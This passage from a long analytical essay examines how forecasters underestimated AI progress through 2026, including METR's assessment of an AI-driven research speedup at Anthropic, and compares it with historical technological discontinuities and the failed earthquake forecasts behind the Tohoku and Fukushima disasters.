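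Todd describes making a similar mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. For the time horizon, Todd predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October. Plain extrapolation beat most individuals in the tournament, but it only works if you extrapolate from the right period, which is hard to choose when the pace is changing.

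### Virology and famous mathematical problems

In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, most biology experts and superforecasters thought that AI would not match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have matched such a team by April 2025. Models could already do what these people were forecasting, or nearly could, so they would have learned more from running the test than from any trend. The test covers only written questions about laboratory problems, so a high score does not mean that AI can do a virologist's job.

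AI Digest's respondents made a milder version of the error. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but the rating also rises if a model gives meaningful help to people with only basic training, and that happened sooner than they expected.

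The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

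A median of 2054 allows some chance of success by 2026, so this miss is not quite as bad as 28 years suggests. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, among others, for probabilities on a similar question, which counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. Aigazine gives the experts' answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If you spread the 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, about 4% falls in 2026, when it happened. The experts took the possibility seriously but put most of the probability much too late.

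Part of the trouble was that people saw a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems nobody has solved. Todd thought the gap might be larger than it turned out to be. This was a reasonable guess in 2025, and FrontierMath data could not have settled it, because every FrontierMath problem has a known answer.

### Money and the wider economy

AI Digest's respondents forecast just over half the revenue that the AI companies actually earned. Epoch AI considered whether some had confused annualized revenue (the current rate scaled to a full year) with total revenue for 2025, but few of the written explanations show this. It also considered the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date; $6.4 billion would have been closer. Even so, many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2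 billion.

Revenue has continued to beat forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd finds they had passed $100 billion by July. Even the "AI 2027" scenario, which describes an unusually rapid takeoff, projected $38 billion a year for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

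The growth rate has also been rising. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives it as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Part of the rise comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would grow faster each year even if neither company sped up. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $0.9 billion. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic tenfold, their total grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. That total would be about $28 billion after one year, so extrapolating each company separately would have brought forecasters much closer to the actual figure.

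Some forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The forecasters who expected the most from AI have somewhat overestimated its pace. By Todd's account, the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in "AI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario and found that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in its original graph. That graph contained an error, though, and plotting the underlying model correctly would have given an almost exactly right forecast.

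### Has progress itself sped up?

A steeper trend than people expected can explain many of these misses. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether the trend has also become steeper recently. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

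METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are less trustworthy. Many models also now score close to the maximum on companies' own benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

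METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but attributes about 80% of the present speedup to AI. Most of the evidence for that 80% is secret. Anthropic removed intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders have to trust the judgment of a small team, equivalent to two and a half people working for eleven weeks. The team was open about its limits, which helps, and it disclosed that one member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during that time.

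Doubling the pace of AI progress through AI would take much more than twice the research labor, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

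Ten times the labor here means every researcher doing ten days' work in a day, not hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve, which is consistent with METR's estimate. Both numbers are rough, and people are not very good judges of their own productivity, but the agreement is some evidence for the estimate. It would have been very hard to believe if staff had reported a speedup of 1.5.

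Anthropic's account shows how hard it would be to settle a bet on such a doubling. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. A forecast of a doubling by August would therefore have been wrong according to the company's public statement, but perhaps right according to METR's reading of the same evidence.

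In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that progress in released models alone can also be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with an unchanged pace otherwise. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, scores keep rising faster after the jump, and the estimated speedup goes from about 1.7 to 1.9. The case for an acceleration rather than a single jump therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

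#### How badly did forecasters miss it?

Attributing 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to AI gives a speedup of roughly 1.7-fold, to which the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on this reading, the acceleration came five months earlier than in "AI 2027". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its model Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been saying similar things for some time.

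The size of the forecasting error depends on which of METR's figures is right. If you start from 1.4, the figure across all developers, and attribute the same 80% to AI, the speedup is only about 1.3. That is the top of Greenblatt's range, and the AI Futures model's 4% would then look reasonable. METR's central estimate is still uncertain, unlike a medal result at the Olympiad.

Google DeepMind's reports are mixed, but most of the evidence is against a general acceleration. The company said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu,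 one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both companies have reasons to present their progress in a particular way, and only Anthropic has had an outside team examine the basis for its figures. Progress has probably accelerated at Anthropic, but an acceleration across the industry is less certain and seems to be smaller if it exists.

### How many separate mistakes were there?

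A long list of failed forecasts can mislead, because questions that surprised people are more likely to make the list. Test makers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and commentators then write about the ones that models mastered fastest. This objection applies less to the tournament than to most of the record, because its questions date from 2022 and the institute scored all 38 that had resolved. It also applies less to AI Digest's survey, because Epoch AI reported every answer, including those that were too high.

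Counting misses before the forecasts' deadlines also biases the record toward underestimates. Suppose half of a panel's forecasts for December 2026 are too low and half are too high. By October, some of the low forecasts have already failed because AI has passed the predicted score, but a high forecast cannot fail until the year is over. Anyone who counts misses in October will find only underestimates. Several of LEAP's misses are of this kind, and so is the 2054 date for a famous mathematical problem. They are real misses, but the forecasts that will turn out too high cannot be counted yet. The deadlines for the Olympiad gold forecasts and AI Digest's questions have passed, so this bias does not affect them.

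The misses are also related. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all involve mathematics or programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train reasoning models on the results. Someone who underestimated how much this training would improve the models was bound to be wrong on all four, so it would be fairer to count the misses as one large mistake about reasoning models than as four.

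But forecasters have made the same kind of mistake at different times, for different reasons. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models existed. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published, but whose conclusions are its author's own, found that participants in an even earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered prize money for accuracy, underestimated progress on benchmarks. With the surprises from reasoning models since late 2024 and the probable acceleration of 2026, that makes about four occasions on which progress was faster than most forecasters expected. If the four errors were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all four would be underestimates about 6% of the time. That is suggestive evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but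 it is much weaker than the dozens of beaten benchmarks make it seem.

Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged six years later that they had got the overall pace about right. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks. But the superforecasters in the tournament, who gave the lowest probabilities, did worst on AI. People have underestimated AI's pace more often than overestimated it, and the error seems largest among generalists and on questions about mathematics.

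Clear jumps are much rarer than missed forecasts. A discontinuity is measured from the previous trend, and nobody had measured a trend in AI's ability to solve famous problems, so the 28-year gap between 2054 and 2026 is not a 28-year discontinuity. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% in one step, but the benchmark was so new that there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

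Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate, because it gained about seven months over the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that it may belong to a new tier of larger models, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend as spending on computing power returns to normal. Anthropic may also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain. Even if the whole gain is real, seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Nothing in AI has yet contradicted a forecaster who gave a ten-year jump a 0.5% chance.

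None of these misses involved a near-zero probability. The lowest clear figure for something that then happened was the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold. The misses are good reason to distrust a forecast of 2% or 5% that AI will reach some level of ability within a few years, especially from people who have not followed the field closely. They are only indirect evidence about a 0.1% forecast of a sudden leap. The history of other technologies offers many more cases for judging that kind of forecast.

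## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

AI Impacts spent about five years looking for jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some measure more than 100 years ahead of a clear earlier trend, and five more that each put a measure 10 to 100 years ahead. The table lists the first ten, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size.

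| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
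| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

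Some of these jumps may have had little to do with new technology. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had wanted one. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from Facebook, Quora, a bounty, and a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs, among other places. For each suggestion, they looked for a measure with usable historical data. If someone had suggested that fishing hooks suddenly got stronger, for example, they might have looked up the strength of hooks or how many fish a single hook could catch. They left out measures that nobody cares about. They never finished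 investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and the rest led to 38 trends (Grace also gives the number as 37).

The researchers treated each trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and usually chose the exponential when in doubt. If progress suddenly sped up, they waited for two jumps in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more this way. A researcher then judged whether each one clearly broke from an established trend. Only 20 did, and 14 of those were larger than a century. There were fewer events than jumps because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The judgments were subjective, but Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten large events.

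### Where the jumps came from

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. That alone would not guarantee a jump, since jet engines can push a car much faster than ordinary engines can, but the first jet cars to break the land speed record did so by only a little. Nuclear weapons couldn't start out that weak because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to get going.

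A reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon as weak as 10 tons of TNT. But that weapon was small, so its power per kilogram was still much closer to other nuclear weapons' than to TNT's.

Physics gave advance warning of this jump. By about 1939, six years before the first nuclear weapon exploded, most physicists thought such a weapon was plausible. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating a trend, because there were no earlier, weaker nuclear weapons.

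The transatlantic flight was more predictable. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump in 1919 was larger because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before one made the crossing.

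The missile is an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and can only go far by going fast. If you ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at the best angle has a ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the range. For 1,600 miles, that is about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier system in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* is a plane that flew at 288 knots in 1945. So as long as rockets improved faster than planes, the first missile to cross the ocean was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

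Someone who followed the range of planes or rockets could have predicted both jumps, but not from the list of Atlantic records alone. Picking the right second trend is easier in hindsight. *Description vs simulated prediction* separates what happened from whether a forecaster at the time would have seen hints. In 1910, a forecaster would have had to guess that planes, of all the new machines of the time, would replace liners.

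Superconductors are an example of a jump that began a faster trend. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K, and in 1987 they found a related one, YBCO, that did so at 93 K. That second increase, of 58 K in one year, equaled 141 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the rate after that at 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the old one. No other trend pointed to the jump. The best hint was the 1986 ceramic, which showed a year ahead that the supposed limit was wrong.

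Whether the faster trend lasted depends on whether you count materials under very high pressure, which have produced the only significant gains since 1993, according to *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching*. At normal pressure, the record stayed at 133 K for 33 years (James 2026, *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*). It rose to 151 K when Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues squeezed a known material and quickly released the pressure (2026, *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*). The normal-pressure record has therefore risen by an average of 0.55 K a year since 1993, not much faster than before 1986.

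Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of the 15 at least one such change came with a jump. But most of the 88 jumps probably brought no lasting change of pace, so the 14 of 15 figure doesn't mean that a jump in AI would probably start an acceleration. A trend can also accelerate without a large jump. Around the time jet cars arrived, the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of the trend line through all the earlier ones.

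### From a yearly rate to a forecast

The trends had large robust jumps at an average rate of 0.1% a year. Suppose this rate also holds for a particular measure of AI ability and stays constant. The chance of at least one jump in ten years is then 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. With 20 such measures, assuming they are independent, the chance that at least one jumps in ten years is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

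Both numbers are correct. The 1% is the chance of a jump in a single measure named in advance, and the 18% is the chance of a jump in at least one of the 20. If people in 2036 are arguing about a huge jump in AI, they will have picked the measure after seeing it jump, so 18% is the better estimate of how likely that argument is.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same few companies' models drive most measures of AI. If a single cause moved all 20 measures together, the chance of a jump among them would fall back to 1%. The rate is also uncertain. The 0.1% is an average over trends, so a trend with fifty years of data counts as much as one with five thousand. AI Impacts gets only about 0.02% when it pools all the years, though thousands of early years with poor data pull that figure down. At 0.02%, the chance of a jump would be 0.2% for a single measure and 4% for at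 least one of 20 independent measures.

Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps in them. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, gives the same warning about the *Great Eastern*, which came to Sempere's attention because it was surprising. AI Impacts may also have missed jumps, because it studied some trends for only part of their history, but this smaller bias would make the figures too low.

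The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to earlier growth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses British warships as a stand-in for all earlier ships. It puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of trend in cargo capacity if the earlier growth was exponential. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date. On that curve, the ship was only about 11 years ahead in capacity, or 13 in weight.

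The smaller figure is weak evidence that the jump was small. The hyperbolic curve for capacity reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it, however big. The curve also soon failed as a forecast, because nobody built a longer ship until 1899. Sempere uses that 41-year wait as the size of the jump in length.

The size of a jump depends on how progress is measured. Sempere calculates that Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in the time it takes to go around the world, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as equal progress. Nuclear weapons, the largest jump in the table, were not clearly a jump in value for money. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about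 $10,000 for a ton of TNT. The atomic bomb figure excludes development costs, and the TNT figure excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well the product does its job. Including the less clear cases, AI Impacts found 32 large jumps in 16 trends for single features and none in six trends for overall performance. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference suggests giving a lower probability to a jump in a broad index of AI ability than to one on a narrow test.

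A more basic problem is that the same jump looks bigger in a slow field when it is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The power of explosives had doubled about twice in a thousand years before nuclear weapons added about eleven doublings. If explosives had been doubling every year, the same weapons would have been only about ten years ahead of trend.

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, has recently been growing about tenfold a year. A jump of ten years of progress at that rate would take it from three hours to more than three million years. Forecasters are right to give a jump of that size a near-zero probability, and the 0.1% rate, which is for jumps ten times as long, is too high for a measure like this one. The rate also can't be used to estimate the chance of jumps of a few months, because AI Impacts didn't count jumps under ten years.

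### Whether AI is a special case

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts considered eleven arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies and found none convincing, though it called the question open. One is that a company that has built one human-level AI can quickly make many copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that a new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse and already has many copies. Another is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that someone will find in one step. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare.

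A similar reply applies to the feedback argument, since feedback loops are common but very few grow fast enough to take over. AI Impacts said it would find the argument stronger if quantitative models showed very fast growth. Some now do, including the estimates by Chan and colleagues, but they mainly support an acceleration.

AI Impacts seems too dismissive of thresholds. According to one argument about thresholds, an AI system has to be good enough at everything before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some things. AI Impacts answered that one technology often replaces another without a large jump, but said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of any kind. Its later results include two that fit the pattern, the transatlantic flight and the missile, and by 2020 Grace thought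 jumps were more common than they had seemed.

Something similar could happen with AI research. A system might do each step of a project a hundred times as fast as a person but make a fatal mistake every few hours. It couldn't finish a month-long project on its own, so its speed wouldn't affect the record time for finishing one. Once it became reliable enough, the record would fall suddenly. Forecasters could see this coming by watching the time horizon, just as they could have watched the range of planes. The jump would be smaller than it was for flight if people could correct the system's mistakes along the way, which nobody could do for a plane that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic.

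AI Impacts also makes an economic argument against thresholds as a cause of jumps. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and buyers would pay much more for guns that did, so value for money would rise smoothly even if bullet speed jumped. The cost of the early atomic bombs fits this argument. But the argument is much less comforting to someone worried about what a weapon or an AI system can do, regardless of its cost.

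A debate about human evolution is harder to settle. Humans became far more successful than other apes in an evolutionarily short time, which might mean that small improvements in a mind can have huge effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so a process aimed at them might have produced them more gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the online discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, does not see why this answers the observation that humans improved so quickly.

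Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued in the same discussion that the important jumps will come from new systems that learn much faster than older ones, and that one might "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". Grace replied that "discontinuity" in this research usually means a new system doing much better than the previous one. So they disagree more about how likely such a system is than about the definition.

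According to another participant in the discussion, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg have given one reason AI might jump ahead of trend. If someone finds a much better algorithm when plenty of computing power is already available, they can use it at full scale immediately. This resembles the flight case, with years of progress in hardware instead of speed. The more computing power companies buy for today's methods, the more will be available for a better one.

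Yudkowsky also objects to using a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Average progress in technology may tell us something about AI if the same process produces both, but putting AI in the class does not show that it belongs there. A narrower class avoids some of this problem but leaves very little data. AI Impacts studied two AI trends, 34 years of chess programs and two years of image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. Even if AI had a 1% chance of such a jump each year, there would be a 70% chance of seeing none in 36 years of data.

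## Earthquakes larger than experts thought possible

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, sent a tsunami over sea walls 10 meters high and left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. The Japanese government had updated its long-term earthquake forecasts for that coast only the year before, with advice from leading seismologists. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) reports that the forecasts gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, part of the Tohoku coast, within 30 years. They did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake. The 2011 earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as the magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the forecasts.

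### How magnitude 9 dropped out of the forecast

The 2011 earthquake happened at the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. Official forecasters had divided the trench into segments and given each one a largest expected earthquake, generally between magnitude 7 and 8. An earthquake's magnitude depends mainly on how much of the fault slips, so these limits made sense if segments always broke separately, but that year five of them broke together.

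The forecasters implicitly gave magnitude 9 a probability of zero by leaving ruptures of many segments out of the model. For example, suppose that each of five segments breaks about once a century. If they break independently, all five will break in the same year about once in ten billion years. But if a rupture that starts at one end has an even chance of crossing each boundary, one in sixteen such ruptures will break all five segments, or about one every 1,600 years.

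The low limits had some scientific support. *Seismicity and the Subduction Process* (Ruff and Kanamori, 1980) compared the largest known earthquakes at subduction zones, where one plate slides under another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to happen only where the sinking plate was younger than 80 million years and moved faster than 50 millimeters a year. This made physical sense because young plates are warmer and more buoyant, so they should press harder against the plate above, and faster movement should add friction. The Pacific plate off Tohoku moves fast enough but is more than 120 million years old, so it did not meet the age condition.

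Even so, Ruff and Kanamori's relationship allowed a magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 there, as *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) points out. The official maximum was around 7.7, so the relationship doesn't fully explain it. Ruff and Kanamori's work made it easier to believe that giant earthquakes were missing from the records because they couldn't happen. The division into segments then lowered the limit further.

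In December 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the relationship allowed only about magnitude 8. McCaffrey (2007), in *The Next Great Earthquake*, suggested that short records could have produced some of the apparent pattern. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 20 meters of plate movement, which takes 200 to 1,000 years to build up because plates converge at 2 to 10 centimeters a year. Reliable records in most places cover only a century. Zones where plates converge faster have these earthquakes more often, so they are more likely to have one on record. The world had five such earthquakes in a century, within one of the number McCaffrey expected from plate speeds and chance alone.

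McCaffrey concluded that magnitude 9 earthquakes were improbable rather than impossible in the other zones. A follow-up paper in 2008 estimated that Japan should have one about every 532 years, according to Kagan and Jackson. In 2011, the official forecast did not yet reflect this work.

### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Seismologists can estimate how often giant earthquakes happen in a place where nobody has recorded one. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. The US Geological Survey's table *Earthquakes Magnitude 7.0 and Greater in 2009* gives worldwide averages of 1,319 earthquakes a year from magnitude 5 to 5.9, 134 from 6 to 6.9, 17 from 7 to 7.9 and one of magnitude 8 or higher. The last drop is steeper than tenfold, but the counts roughly follow the law. Because energy rises so fast with magnitude, the energy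 of earthquakes has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell-shaped curve.

Suppose earthquakes in a trench arrive at random and follow the law exactly, with one of magnitude 7 or more every five years on average. The trench should then have one of magnitude 9 or more every 500 years on average. A century of records has an 82% chance of containing no earthquake that large, and the largest earthquake recorded might well be about magnitude 8.3. The table shows what happens if a forecaster rules out anything above 8.3.

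| Magnitude | Average interval | True chance in 30 years | Forecast with a maximum of 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 5 years | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 8 or more | 50 years | 45% | 26% |
| 9 or more | 500 years | 6% | 0% |

The forecast for magnitude 7 is almost perfect, so a good record on common earthquakes would not reveal the mistake. The earthquakes in the last row cause most of the damage.

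The law can't continue upward forever. Each step up in magnitude brings a tenth as many earthquakes, each with 32 times as much energy, so the total energy would roughly triple with every step. Kagan and Jackson use this fact to estimate the upper limit. Over long periods, earthquakes must account for all the movement between the plates except any that happens without earthquakes. You can therefore count the moderate earthquakes, extend the law upward, and work out how large the biggest ones must be to make up the total.

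The Kurile Trench, just north of the Japan Trench, is a rough example. Its recorded earthquakes reached magnitude 8 and accounted for about a third of the plate movement, so seismologists assumed that most of the rest happened without earthquakes. Extending the law to magnitude 9 would triple the earthquakes' share, to nearly all of the movement. Geologists later found deposits from ancient tsunamis there, evidence of much larger earthquakes than any on record.

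For the world's major subduction zones, Kagan and Jackson's method gives upper limits of magnitude 9.0 to 9.7, with no reliable difference between zones. These limits are less certain than they look in hindsight. Hirose, Maeda and Yoshida point out in *Maximum Magnitude of Subduction-Zone Earthquake around Eastern Japan* that the share of plate movement that causes earthquakes is very uncertain. Doubling or halving such an input changes the estimated limit by about 0.6 of a magnitude. Kagan's own estimate in 1997 was only 8.5 to 8.7.

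But a much simpler check would have ruled out the official maximum. Kagan and Jackson tested which upper limits on magnitude fitted the earthquakes recorded from Japan to Kamchatka between 1977 and 2010. Any limit above about 8.2 fitted the data, and so did having no limit.

Some seismologists still think that certain subduction zones can't produce magnitude 9 earthquakes. *Subduction zone geometry*, from the French national research agency CNRS, reports that the largest recorded earthquakes are smaller where the sinking plate curves more sharply. Curvature may really limit earthquake size, but the evidence is the largest earthquake recorded in each zone, the same kind of evidence that misled people before.

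Recent estimates of the average interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes off Tohoku range from about 260 to 1,000 years. If these earthquakes occur at random, the chance of one in any 30-year period is between 3% and 11%. A good forecast in 2010 would therefore still have been fairly low, perhaps 5%, but the official model put the probability at zero.

### The Fukushima tsunami estimate

Some evidence for larger tsunamis was easy to find. Stone tablets in some Tohoku villages marked the height of past tsunamis and warned people not to build below the tablets. In 2001 geologists published a study of deposits from a tsunami that struck the coast in 869. They estimated that the earthquake behind it had a magnitude of 8.3, which was too low to suggest a magnitude 9 but well above the official maximum.

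The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had a more specific warning. In 2002 a government panel concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the trench, and put the chance at roughly 20% over 30 years. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO used this finding to calculate that water could reach 15.7 meters above sea level at the plant. The reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 meters high, and the plant's defenses assumed a tsunami of less than 6 meters.

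TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumption, so they asked a society of civil engineers to study it further and built no new defenses in the meantime. The company reported the 15.7-meter figure to its regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power.

Acting on the estimate might not have prevented the accident. When Japan's Supreme Court cleared the government of liability in 2022, it found that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was much larger and came from more directions. But waterproofing the backup power supply, or moving it uphill, would have helped against both the estimated tsunami and the real one.

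Although experts had not anticipated a magnitude 9 earthquake, TEPCO's engineers had calculated the danger without assuming one. Its managers treated uncertainty about that danger as a reason to wait, and a better probability might not have changed their decision.

### Can one earthquake refute a map?

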